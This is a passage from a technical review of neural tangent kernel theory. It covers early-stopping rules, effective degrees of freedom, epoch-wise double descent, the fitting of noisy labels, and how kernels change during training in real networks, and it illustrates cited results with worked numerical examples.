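Hu and colleagues also proved that when the same network is trained on noisy labels without a penalty, for too short or too long a time, its error at new inputs stays above a positive constant however large n is. In the units used here, training is too short if t stays below some constant, because the model has not yet fully fitted even the leading direction. It is too long if t exceeds a multiple of log(n)/s_n, where s_n is the smallest eigenvalue of K/n. By t = log(n)/s_n, the unfitted fraction is at most 1/n in every direction, so the model has fitted nearly all the noise.

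The best stopping time lies between these limits, but they are too far apart to locate it. For the kernel model, Hu and colleagues proved that some stopping time achieves the optimal rate, and that the error stays above a constant if training never stops. Results from Mallinar and colleagues suggest this leftover error is about σ²/d. For networks with several hidden layers on a sphere, Li and colleagues proved a slightly weaker statement, that the error of the fully trained network falls more slowly than any power of n.

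In simulations with 100 inputs from a square, Hu and colleagues found that neither the NTK nor a network with two hidden layers of 500 units recovered the target well without regularisation. Early stopping and a ridge penalty worked about equally well for the NTK, but the network with a weight penalty did best.

They then trained networks to separate images of the digits 5 and 8, after adding Gaussian noise to the labels −1 and 1. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the unpenalised network's test error began to rise after about 10,000 steps, while the penalised network's was still flat after 50,000. Stopping the unpenalised network at about 10,000 steps gave an error similar to the penalised network's.

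With less noise, overfitting did little harm, and early stopping of the NTK performed worst of all the methods. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because classification depends only on the sign of a prediction. Small label errors rarely change the sign, so a stopping rule designed for regression stops too soon.

### Effective rank, a rival measure

Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, proposes to summarise the complexity of a network by the effective rank of its kernel matrix at the start of training,

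(tr K)²/‖K‖²,

where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K. This equals the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m.

Shukla proves that the ratio tr(K)²/‖K‖² approaches a constant as the number of training inputs n grows. The trace is about n times the average of k(x, x), and ‖K‖² is about n² times the average of k(x, x')² over pairs of different inputs, so n cancels. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, Shukla measured ratios between 1.0 and 1.3 with training sets of 1,000 to 50,000 images, and interpreted this as a form of implicit regularisation.

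Such values mainly show that one eigenvalue dominates. If the effective rank is R, the largest eigenvalue is at least 1/R of the total, which is 77% for R = 1.3. The remaining eigenvalues barely affect the effective rank, even though they determine what the network can learn beyond the first direction. In Shukla's example, a matrix with eigenvalues 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.1 (the paper miscalculates it as 1.05), yet training would eventually fit all six directions.

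The circle kernel of Basri and colleagues has an effective rank of 4.3. Adding 5 to every kernel value increases only the eigenvalue of the constant function, and the effective rank falls to 1.13. But the degrees of freedom at t = 100 are still 8.6, because the model fits the constant function almost completely by then even without the addition.

*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) rescales all gradients to the same length to avoid a related problem. Without rescaling, two inputs with unrelated gradients of different lengths have an effective rank below 2, although training takes place in two independent directions. Rescaling corrects for differences in gradient length, but not for a direction that all the gradients share. In the two-point example, both gradients already have length 1, since k(x, x) = 1, and the effective rank is still only 1.22.

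The effective rank also does not depend on training time. For the running example with five eigenvalues, it is 1.65, while the degrees of freedom rise from 1.89 at t = 1 to 4.63 at t = 100. For a spectrum of exactly i^(−2), it is 2.5, while the degrees of freedom grow as √t. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel matrix has one large eigenvalue and n − 1 equal small ones, and the effective rank approaches 16 as n grows. With 50,000 examples, that model has 8.4 degrees of freedom at t = 10 and 76 at t = 100.

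A constant limit is not evidence of regularisation either. The degrees of freedom at a fixed training time also approach a constant as n grows, because the eigenvalues of K/n approach the population eigenvalues. Shukla's theorem requires only mild conditions on the size of the kernel values, so it also applies to the Gaussian kernel, whose test error grows without limit when it interpolates noisy labels.

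## When should training stop, and does stopping always help?

The best stopping time depends on the target function, which is unknown, so statisticians have to estimate the stopping time from the data. The simplest way is to hold out some examples and stop when the error on them starts to rise, but this leaves fewer examples for training. Several rules train on all the examples and choose the stopping time using the kernel's eigenvalues, the noise level or the way the labels spread across the eigenvectors.

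Stopping early does not always help. As training continues, the test error can stay flat, or rise and then fall again. For some kernels it keeps falling until the model fits every label, even when many of the labels are random.

### A rule based on the eigenvalues and the noise level

Raskutti and colleagues stop training when a bound on the variance catches up with a bound on the bias. If the target has the form φ(x)·θ*, the average squared bias is at most ‖θ*‖²/(2et), as the section on filters showed. The variance is at most σ²C(t)/n, where

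C(t) = Σ min(1, t s_i).

C(t) is a cruder version of the effective degrees of freedom, and df(t) always lies between 0.63 C(t) and C(t). The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues s_i of K/n and estimate the noise variance σ².
2. Calculate C(t) as training proceeds.
3. Stop just before σ²C(t)/n first exceeds 1/(4e²t), which is about 0.034/t.

Up to the stopping time, the error on the training inputs is at most 4/(et) with high probability. After that, the expected error is at least σ²C(t)/(4n), a bound that keeps growing until the model has fitted every direction. For a power-law spectrum, the stopping time grows as n^(a/(a+1)), which gives the best possible rate for targets with source condition r = 1/2. With the kernel min(x, x'), for which a = 2, the error should fall as n^(−2/3). Simulations with 10 to 300 examples, each repeated 10,000 times, matched this prediction.

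The constants in the stopping rule are conservative, so it can stop training too early. In the simulation described earlier, with 100 inputs and a V-shaped target, the rule stops training after 10 steps, but the error was lowest at about 20.

The rule also assumes that ‖θ*‖ is at most 1. If the norm is R > 1, one can divide the labels by R, which reduces the noise variance to σ²/R² and lengthens training. Averyanov and Celisse consider this the rule's main drawback, because R is usually unknown.

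The labels affect the stopping time only through the estimate of σ². The formula for df therefore remains valid, but the rule does not stop earlier when the target is easy. If r is above 1/2, the best stopping time is shorter than the rule's, and the rule's error still falls only as n^(−a/(a+1)).

Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with two others. One trained on half the data and stopped when the error on the other half first rose. The other stopped when the training error plus (2σ²/n) df(t) first rose. With more than 50 examples, their rule had the lowest error. However, the target in this test had a length of exactly 1, as their rule assumes, and they note that the other two may perform better when the kernel does not suit the target.

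### Stopping when the training error reaches the noise level

A model that matched the target exactly would have an expected training error of σ². Under the discrepancy principle, which comes from the study of unstable equations, training stops when the training error falls to this level.

In the running example with five eigenvalues and σ² = 1, the expected training error falls to 1 at about t = 1.5. The expected error there is 0.86, compared with 0.60 at the best time, t = 6. Stopping at t = 1.5 is too early because the model has already fitted some of the noise, which lowers the training error. This effect shrinks as n grows relative to df.

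A second problem, which remains in large samples, is that the average squared noise in a dataset is not exactly σ². If the noise is normally distributed, this average typically differs from σ² by about σ²√(2/n), or 0.045σ² for 1,000 examples. The errors at good and bad stopping times may differ by much less than that, so chance can largely determine when the training error crosses the threshold. Nguyen and Mücke (2026) report in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* that earlier work on spectral cut-off showed that rules based on the raw training error cannot achieve a rate better than n^(−1/2).

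Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, reduce the randomness by giving less weight to the directions with small eigenvalues, where most of the noise lies. They weight each squared residual component by its shrinkage factor at some fixed time T. For gradient flow, training then stops at the first t for which

Σ (1 − exp(−T s_i)) exp(−2t s_i)(u_i·y)² ≤ σ² df(T).

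The right-hand side is the expected value of the weighted sum when the residual is pure noise. The weighted average now fluctuates randomly by about σ²√(2V)/n, where V is the variance count at time T. For s_i = i^(−2), n = 1,000 and T = 100, V is about 10 and the fluctuation is 0.0044σ², a tenth of its previous size.

T is difficult to choose. If it is too small, the weighted sum leaves out unfitted signal along the weaker directions. If it is too large, the random fluctuations return. Nguyen and Mücke find that training stops too soon in both cases. They therefore check the condition at T = t, et, e²t and so on up to n, and stop only when it holds at all of them. They prove that this rule gives the best possible rate for every r of at least 1/2, without using r or the decay rate of the eigenvalues. It does need the noise variance, which one can estimate.

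Computing all the eigenvalues takes on the order of n³ operations. To reduce this cost, Nguyen and Mücke approximate the kernel with M random features and increase M until

(log n)/M ≤ df/n

at the stopping time. The rule therefore chooses the size of the model as well as the training time. In their simulations, M usually ended up near d√n, where d is the number of input coordinates. With a Gaussian kernel, both on simulated data and on measurements of the strength of concrete, the rule with a single T stopped too early and its stopping times varied more.

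The guarantee also extends to networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The rule runs on the kernel model given by the network's starting NTK, and the network then trains for the time the rule selects. For networks, log n in the condition above becomes (log n)⁸. The algorithm only tries widths up to n, so if the constant in the condition is 1, no width can satisfy the condition until n is about 2 × 10¹¹. The experiments test the rule only on kernel models, not on trained networks.

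### Estimating the stopping time by maximum likelihood

Yao and colleagues treat the training time as an unknown parameter of a statistical model of the labels. As the comparison with ridge regression showed, gradient flow stopped at time t is the best method if the target is concentrated on the leading directions so that the component c_i = u_i·y of the labels has variance proportional to exp(t s_i). Each training time therefore corresponds to a guess about how steeply the squared components rise with the eigenvalue. The guess at t = 0 is that they don't rise at all, which means the labels are pure noise.

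The rule selects the t that makes the observed components most likely, using a standard method called restricted maximum likelihood (REML). This is the t that minimises

n ln(Σ c_i² exp(−t s_i)) + t Σ s_i.

The function is convex, so it has a single minimum unless all the eigenvalues are equal. Each product c_i² exp(−t s_i) multiplies a label component by what remains of it in the residual. At the minimum, these products are uncorrelated with the eigenvalues. The correlation is positive if training stops too soon and negative if it continues too long.

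Yao and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the ratio of the error at the chosen stopping time to the lowest error at any time tends to 1. The noise need not be normally distributed, but nearly all the signal must lie along directions whose eigenvalues are far above the average. Both errors include the unavoidable noise variance σ², so if σ² stays fixed as n grows, the theorem guarantees only that the rest of the error vanishes, and gives no rate.

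The running example violates the condition on the signal. The average eigenvalue is 1.06, but the target has components of 9 and 4 along directions with smaller eigenvalues, 1 and 0.25. If every squared label component equals its expected value, the rule stops training at t = 0.73, where the expected error is 1.29, about twice the minimum.

Training also stopped too early in simulations by Yao and colleagues, although this did less harm. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 1,000 examples of three functions. REML chose 104, 124 and 27 steps, but the best stopping times were 3.7 to 8.9 times longer. Its test errors were 0.138, 0.146 and 0.821, compared with 0.139, 0.149 and 0.827 when they held out a third of the data to choose the stopping time. REML took about 80 seconds or less, while validation took more than 9,800 seconds because it requires evaluating the network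 at many points during training.

Yao and colleagues also predicted four clinical measurements, including cholesterol and body mass index, from 20 blood proteins each, using data on 42,054 people in the UK Biobank health study. The test error of a network with 4,000 hidden units first fell and then rose during training. REML stopped training after 33 to 140 steps, when the model had between 78 and 191 effective degrees of freedom. Its test errors, as fractions of each measurement's variance, were 0.001 to 0.002 lower than those from validation. The method needs a fixed kernel and squared loss, and they list changing kernels and classification as problems for future work.

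### Must the test error fall and then rise?

In high dimensions, further training may have almost no effect on the test error, whereas these rules assume that it eventually does harm. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) compares kernel gradient flow on a finite sample with the same training on unlimited data. In the first stage, the training and test errors fall together. In the second, the training error keeps falling while the test error barely changes. In the third, the finite-sample model has fitted its data and stops improving, while the model with unlimited data continues to learn.

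The earlier worked example with 100 training examples, ten strong features and 10,000 weak ones has a plateau of this kind. Ten eigenvalues of K/n are near 1 and the other 90 are near 0.01. By t = 10 the model has learned the strong directions, and its training error is about 0.74. By t = 300 it has also fitted almost all the noise, and its training error is about 0.002. Between these two times the test error stays between about 1.11 and 1.12, so the exact stopping time hardly matters.

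The test error can also fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute this to the model learning different directions at different speeds. Each direction has its own best stopping time, after which its error rises towards σ², and the total error is the sum of these U-shaped curves. If the model starts to overfit one direction long before it has learned another, the sum can have two dips.

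For example, suppose that there are two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, that the target's squared components along them are 1 and 4, and that the noise variance is 1. The expected squared distance from the target on the training inputs is:

| Training time t | Error, direction 1 | Error, direction 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.77 | 2.34 |
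| 10 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 2.14 |
| 161 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rule that stops at the first rise would end training near t = 0.7, with more than twice the lowest error.

Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, in linear regression with many more examples than features, the test error is close to a sum of U-shaped curves, so this second descent does not require more parameters than examples. They disagree with Nakkiran and colleagues, who had conjectured that it occurs because longer training increases the model's effective complexity, just as adding parameters does. In the table, the error peaks when the model has only about one of its two degrees of freedom.

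Their explanation also suggests fixing this by giving each direction its own step size, so that all the curves reach their minimum together. In the example, this lowers the best average error from 0.90 to 0.65. The ideal step sizes depend on the unknown target, but one can tune them by trial and error.

In a neural network, it is easier to change the step size of a whole layer. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random labels, and observed double descent. The largest singular values of the matrix of output gradients belonged mostly to the final layer, so this layer learned faster than the others. A smaller step size for the final layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error. For ResNet-18, a smaller step size in the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz have no theorem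 for these networks, but changing the layers' speeds had the predicted effect, which supports their explanation.

### Deep networks that do not benefit from stopping

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested whether fitting random labels harms predictions on other images. They trained a network on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars (20% of the total), each labelled cat or dog at random. They measured test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and memorisation error, the fraction of training cars whose random label the network got wrong.

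The experiments used networks of several depths with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per image, trained with squared loss for 1,500 passes through the data. Each run was repeated about 30 times. In small or shallow networks, and in a network in which only the output layer was trained, the test error eventually rose as the memorisation error fell. This rise was essentially absent in the larger, deeper networks, which reached their lowest test error after they had classified every car according to its random label.

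The result held up in several further experiments:

- With cross-entropy loss, randomly altered images and a falling learning rate, the test error of five network types settled on a plateau close to its lowest value.
- When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, deep networks still did best after memorising them, though with squared loss some had a visible rise afterwards.
- For a residual network, the test error stayed near its minimum with 1,536 to 9,216 training images and with up to 80% of the labels random.

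These networks matched the sign of every random label, but their squared loss was still above zero and falling when training ended, so they had not strictly interpolated the labels.

Heckel and Yilmaz did observe a rise in test error with 20% random labels, but they used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and different training settings. The two findings are also compatible, because Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compare the final test error with the lowest one, so a temporary rise in the middle of training would not count as a benefit of stopping.

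### A kernel model in which interpolation is best

To show that this behaviour is possible in theory, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse kernel gradient flow on the classification problem from the earlier comparison with ridge regression. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and n grows in proportion to d. The labels are the signs of a linear function, except for a fraction ε that are random. The test error is the probability of predicting the wrong sign on a new input.

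The kernel is a smooth function h(x·x'/d). For two different inputs in high dimensions, x·x'/d is close to zero, so the kernel is nearly linear there. For an input paired with itself it is 1, and the nonlinear terms matter. The kernel matrix is therefore approximately

K ≈ h'(0) (XXᵀ/d + ρI), with ρ = (h(1) − h(0) − h'(0))/h'(0),

plus a constant that does not affect the result. The linear part XXᵀ/d learns the rule. The part ρI lets the model fit each training label separately, with almost no effect on predictions at new inputs. So ρ measures how much of the kernel serves to memorise labels relative to learning the rule.

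Once training is complete, the model predicts new inputs as if it had fitted the linear part alone with a ridge penalty of size ρ. The best penalty is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. The correlation between a label and the linear function is (1 − ε)√(2/π), and everything the linear function cannot explain acts as noise, so the best penalty is

ρ* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random, 1.45 for 20% and 5.28 for 50%. There are three cases:

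- If ρ is below ρ*, the built-in penalty is too weak. The test error eventually rises, and early stopping helps.
- If ρ is above ρ*, the test error falls until the model fits every label, but the penalty is stronger than it should be, so another kernel would do better.
- If ρ equals ρ*, the interpolating model has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any training time.

Stark and Steinberger's result for explicit ridge penalties has the same form. The threshold does not depend on random starting values or on the number of examples per dimension, n/d, which changes the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d but neither ρ nor ρ*. When ρ is at least ρ*, any rule that stops training at a finite time, such as the discrepancy principle, makes the predictions worse.

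Even below the threshold, the benefit of stopping can be small. For a kernel with ρ = 1.89, stopping helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped this benefit across noise levels and sample sizes, and the highest gain marked on their map is 0.4 percentage points. Kernels with a stronger linear part can benefit more. With 10% random labels, n/d = 1.5 and ρ = 0.11, their formulas give a test error of 26.8% for the interpolating model. The lowest possible error for any kernel is 24.6%, so stopping early could lower the error by at most 2.2 percentage points.

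Ridge regression reaches that lowest error when the kernel's linear part is strong enough that ρ < ρ*, but early stopping does not. The penalty that works is nλ = h'(0)(ρ* − ρ), which raises the total penalty to ρ*. Gradient flow falls short because its factor along a direction where XXᵀ/d has eigenvalue ℓ contains exp(−t h'(0)(ℓ + ρ)). At any finite time, this factor cannot be proportional to the ideal one, ℓ/(ℓ + ρ*), over a whole range of eigenvalues.

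Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked the theory by simulating a Gaussian kernel without the linear approximation, and the simulated error curves agreed with its predictions. On the images of cats, dogs and cars, test error rose late in training for some widths of the Gaussian kernel, and rose little or not at all for others. A kernel that gained little from early stopping did not necessarily have the lowest test error.

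The theory assumes that the rule has no preferred direction relative to the inputs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that the threshold can change if the rule lines up with the leading directions of the input distribution.

The analysis does not show that deep networks learn a kernel with the right balance. How feature learning, network size and architecture might produce such a balance remains open. Earlier theories of shallow networks that learn features predicted the opposite, that fitting noisy labels eventually raises the test error.

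## How well does the fixed-kernel account describe real neural networks?

The fixed-kernel account describes wide networks well early in training. In networks of ordinary size, however, the NTK changes considerably, mostly during the first few epochs. This change depends on the labels, so one cannot compute the shrinkage factors or the effective degrees of freedom before training, as one can for a kernel model. Two workarounds are to update the kernel at every training step, or to change some labels, retrain the network and measure how much its fitted values move.

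### What breaks when the kernel changes

If the kernel matrix K_t changes during training, the residual still obeys

dR_t/dt = −(K_t/n)R_t.

If the kernel's eigenvalues change during training but its eigenvectors stay fixed, the directions remain separate, and the shrinkage factor for direction i is 1 − exp(−A_i), where A_i is the integral of its eigenvalue over training time. If the eigenvectors also rotate, the directions mix, and n separate shrinkage factors no longer describe the fit.

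The trace formula for the degrees of freedom fails even in the simpler case. In their review of the field, Li and colleagues describe a model that Li and Lin studied in 2024, in which gradient descent learns the eigenvalues as well as the coefficients. Let z be the labels' component along one direction, and let aβ be the fitted value. Gradient flow on ½(z − aβ)² trains both a and β, starting from a = √s and β = 0. If a stayed fixed, this would be a kernel model with eigenvalue s.

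The tangent kernel's eigenvalue is the sum of the squared derivatives of aβ with respect to a and β, which is a² + β². Since a changes at the rate β(z − aβ) and β at the rate a(z − aβ), the difference a² − β² stays equal to s. The eigenvalue is therefore

√(s² + 4(aβ)²),

which grows as the model fits the signal. For s = 0.1 and t = 2, solving the equation gives:

| Label component z | Fraction fitted, fixed kernel | Fraction fitted, learned kernel | Change in the fit per unit change in z, learned kernel |
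|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 1.31 |

The learned kernel fits weak components at almost the same rate as the fixed kernel, but it fits strong ones much faster. This helps if strong components are mostly signal and weak ones mostly noise.

The last column matters for complexity because, with normally distributed noise, a direction contributes to df the expected change in its fitted value per unit change in the label component. For a fixed kernel, this equals the shrinkage factor. Here, raising z also makes the model learn the whole component faster, so the response is 1.31 even though the model has fitted only 59% of the component. If the noise is small, this direction contributes 1.31 degrees of freedom. The covariance definition of df and the formula for the optimism still hold, but the shrinkage factors no longer sum to df.

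### A guarantee for the start of training

The infinite-width theorem gives no direct guarantee for a network of a given size. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar (2022) compare a finite network trained on n noiseless examples with an ideal kernel model of infinite width trained on unlimited data. The network may have fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, but its activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and its output must be zero at initialization.

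For a time limit T and an accuracy ε, the theorem requires a width m of order T⁴/ε² and a number of training samples n of order T²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, the average squared gap between the network and the kernel model at new inputs is then at most t²ε at every time t up to T. The bound is tighter for the leading eigenfunctions, so the network learns these at close to the rates set by their eigenvalues, at new inputs as well as on the training set.

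If training stops at a fixed time T, the width needs to grow only in proportion to n. Many earlier proofs needed a higher power of n because they followed training until the network fitted every label. The argument is also simpler. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so by time t the parameters have moved at most √t times the square root of the initial loss. In a wide enough network, the kernel barely changes within that distance. Unlike the proof by Lee and colleagues, this argument doesn't require the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive.

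However, the time limit is short. To learn every eigenfunction with an eigenvalue above a threshold λ, the theorem requires a width proportional to λ^(−8) and a sample size proportional to λ^(−6), so halving λ multiplies the width by 256 and the sample size by 64. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the total gap is small only while T is well below n^(1/6) and m^(1/8). With a million examples, n^(1/6) is 10, whereas the best stopping time for a power-law spectrum with a = 2 and a target with r = 1/2 is of order n^(2/3), or 10,000. The true gap may stay small for much longer than the bound guarantees, but Bowman and Montúfar note that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, which their analysis does not cover.

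### How much the kernel changes in practice

In 2020, Fort and co-workers measured how quickly the kernel changes during training. According to *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), they defined a distance between two kernel matrices that ignores their overall size, and a kernel velocity, the rate at which this distance grows. The velocity was high in the first few passes through the data and then dropped quickly. Ignoring size is a limitation, because a kernel that doubled in size without changing shape would have zero velocity but make training twice as fast.

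Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, found a similar pattern in a small residual network on CIFAR-10. They copied a partly trained network, trained the two copies on the same images in different orders, and averaged the final weights. If the gradients of the output had stopped changing before the copying, the network would be linear in its weights from then on, and the averaged weights would give the average of the two copies' predictions. Averaging reduced accuracy when the network was copied early in training. This drop disappeared at roughly the point when the gradients became more stable, although some of them kept changing.

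Researchers have also tested whether the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels during training. Li and colleagues trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and examined the 500 features that feed the last layer. As training progressed, a growing share of the labels' projection onto these features lay along the leading directions. This result concerns only the kernel of the last hidden layer, which is one part of the NTK.

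The step size also affects the kernel. When a real network is trained with step size η, the largest curvature of the loss often rises to about 2/η and stays near that value, a regime called the edge of stability. A fixed-kernel model would diverge above 2/η. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracked the share of the labels along each NTK eigenvector, (u_k·y)²/‖y‖². Larger step sizes shifted these shares towards the leading eigenvectors, and the alignment tended to jump when the curvature fell. With a fixed kernel, step sizes within the stable range affect the trained model almost only through their sum.

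The evidence for alignment is mixed. *Beyond Scaling Curves* tracked networks from initialization to the point of lowest test loss. The eigenvectors of the NTK rotated, but the kernel's alignment with the labels barely changed. The paper concludes that the changes it observed in the kernel's size and effective rank were separate from alignment.

### A new linear model at every step

A trained network may be far from its linearisation around the initial parameters and still be close to linear in its parameters over any single training step. The telescoping model of Jeffares and colleagues therefore linearises the network again at each step. The change in output at step t is approximately ∇f(x; θ_{t−1})·(θ_t − θ_{t−1}), and adding these changes to the starting function approximates the trained network.

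For squared loss and steps of size η on all n examples, the residual after T steps is

R_T = (I − ηK_{T−1}/n) ⋯ (I − ηK_0/n) R_0,

where K_t is the NTK matrix after t steps. If the kernel never changes, the component along u_i shrinks by (1 − η s_i)^T, as in the section on filters. Multiplying out the product, and doing the same at a new input, gives a prediction of the form

f_T(x) = w_T(x)·y + c_T(x),

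where w_T(x) is a vector of n weights on the training labels and c_T(x) comes from the random starting function. Jeffares and colleagues derive the weights for mini-batches, momentum, weight decay and AdamW, a widely used optimiser, as well.

One test of the telescoping model used a ReLU network with three layers of width 200, trained to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart from 1,000 images. With small step sizes, the model's approximation error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single expansion around the starting weights. Its accuracy was visibly the same as the network's throughout training, while the single expansion's accuracy clearly differed later on. AdamW needs smaller step sizes than plain gradient descent to keep the approximation accurate, because it makes larger updates.

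With the weights w(x), one can compute the effective parameter count of Curth and colleagues, n times the average of ‖w(x)‖², for a neural network. Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 5,000 units on 1,000 small grey images of cats and dogs. As the width grew, the test error showed double descent. The count on the training images rose steadily, while the count on new images fell once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. On images of digits, the test error showed a second descent only when 20% of the training labels were wrong.

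They found the same separation in grokking, where the test error falls long after the network has fitted its training set. One experiment was a polynomial regression with 550 training inputs in 100 dimensions, and the other used the digits 3 and 5, with starting weights six times their usual size. In both, the counts on training inputs and new inputs moved apart as the test error fell. When the activation function suited the polynomial poorly, the count on new inputs first rose above the training count while the test error rose, then dropped below it as the test error fell. With ordinary starting weights, the digit network reached a good solution in about 100 steps instead of 100,000, with much lower counts.

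The kernels K_t depend on the labels, so these weights are not those of a linear smoother. In the one-direction example above, the telescoping weight for z = 1 is 0.59, while the actual response to a change in z is 1.31. Therefore σ²‖w(x)‖² is no longer the variance of the prediction, and the count measures how large and uneven the weights are. The count also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the gradient for every training and test example at every step. One run of the double-descent experiment over all widths took about 36 hours on average.

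The telescoping model also shows how the NTK can cause poor predictions at new inputs. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, have the same form with a different kernel. A tree's kernel weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 at any input, whereas the NTK has no such bound. On four tabular datasets, neural networks did worse than boosted trees. As the share of unusual inputs in the test set rose, the networks fell further behind and the largest values of their kernels grew.

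### Measuring complexity by changing labels

Zhou and Landsittel estimate Ye's version of degrees of freedom (df) without using a kernel. They flip some of a dataset's binary labels, refit the network, and repeat until they have flipped every label once. They do this 100 times, each time in a new random order. Then, for each example, they regress the fitted value on the label, and they sum the slopes to estimate df.

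In their main simulation there were 200 examples, and the labels were random and unrelated to the inputs. The networks had one hidden layer and a penalty on the weights:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | df, penalty 0.01 | df, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 binary | 10 | 61 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| 8 binary | 2 | 21 | 32.7 | 19.4 |
| 8 binary | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 |
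| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to a network's degrees of freedom, which can be lower or higher. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so a model that fitted the average label for each combination would have 4 degrees of freedom, however many weights it had. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, and the largest network has close to 16 degrees of freedom. With eight binary inputs, however, a network with 21 weights has 32.7. Training fits both the hidden units and the output weights to the noise, and searching over hidden units adds degrees of freedom, much as searching over subsets does in best subset regression.

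df also depended on where the labels came from. With 1,000 examples, ten continuous inputs, ten hidden units and the weaker penalty, it was higher by 102 (95% interval ±26) when a network of the same shape had generated the labels than when they were coin flips. With two hidden units, it was lower by 2.8. A fixed-kernel model with squared loss would have the same df in both cases. The comparison is not quite clean, though, because these networks used a logistic loss, and the df of a penalised logistic regression also depends somewhat on the labels.

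The same method gave sensible results on real data. Zhou and Landsittel predicted low birth weight for 189 births. A network with ten hidden units, all eight predictors and the weaker penalty had 125 degrees of freedom and a cross-validated loss of 293, much worse than the 117 from predicting the same probability for every birth. Using only the mother's weight and her history of premature labour gave 9.3 degrees of freedom and a loss of 112.

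The main obstacle is computation. Flipping 20 of 200 labels at a time takes 1,000 refits for one dataset, which is feasible for a network with a hundred weights but not for a large one.

### Kernels that adapt to the target

A network gains from a changing kernel if the change puts more of the target in the leading eigenfunctions. Li and colleagues show how much this can matter by comparing two fixed kernels, min(x, x') − xx' and min(x, x'), on the interval from 0 to 1 with the target sin(2πx). The eigenvalues of both kernels fall as i^(−2), and their degrees of freedom are almost the same at any long training time (6.4 and 6.9 at t = 150, with many examples). But the target is the second eigenfunction of the first kernel, whereas it is spread over all the eigenfunctions of the second, with r = 0.75. The best error falls as n^(−1) with the first kernel and as n^(−0.75) with the second.

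In high dimensions the gap can be larger. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs can learn little more than the linear part of the target when n grows somewhat faster than d but slower than d². According to Li and colleagues, Ba and co-workers showed in 2022 that a single gradient step on the hidden weights can overcome a limit of this kind. Their target depended on the input through one unknown direction, and n, d and the width all grew in proportion. The first gradient is close to a rank-one matrix, and the step moves the hidden weights roughly towards that direction. Ridge regression on the new features then does at least as well as on the old ones, and it beats the fixed-kernel limit for some targets if the step size grows with the square root of the width.

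Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, work out how one large gradient step changes the kernel's spectrum in a network with one hidden layer. The step enlarges the eigenvalues aligned with the target and mixes the leading eigenfunctions, combining a function of the input's length with a quadratic function of the target direction. A model that only rescales eigenvalues, like the one with a and β, therefore doesn't capture the mixing.

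Theorists have also begun to prove error rates for kernels that change. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) introduces the effective span dimension, a complexity measure that depends on both the kernel and the target. When the kernel suits the target badly, this dimension is large, and the target belongs to a class that is hard for every method. The paper proves that learning the eigenvalues while the eigenfunctions stay fixed can reduce this dimension during training. Li and Lin had already found an example in which learning the eigenvalues gives a faster error rate than training with fixed eigenvalues can achieve at any stopping time.

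*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses another measure of effective complexity, computed from the matrix of output gradients at the trained weights. It does not require infinite width or small parameter changes. This measure can be lower at the end of training than at the start, whereas the effective degrees of freedom of a fixed-kernel model only increase with training time.

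Penalties on the weights also change the kernel. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) reports that when a wide network is trained with such a penalty, the task strengthens the parts of the kernel aligned with the labels, while the penalty makes the kernel decay. Supervised training then compresses the kernel's spectrum, but the kernel keeps many directions in a simplified model of self-supervised learning, which uses no labels.

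No general theorem covers both rotation and rescaling in a deep network. Li and colleagues propose a simpler model that allows both. In a simulation with 500 directions, the model moved a badly aligned signal towards the leading ones. They do not prove that this lowers the test error.

### The fixed kernel as a baseline

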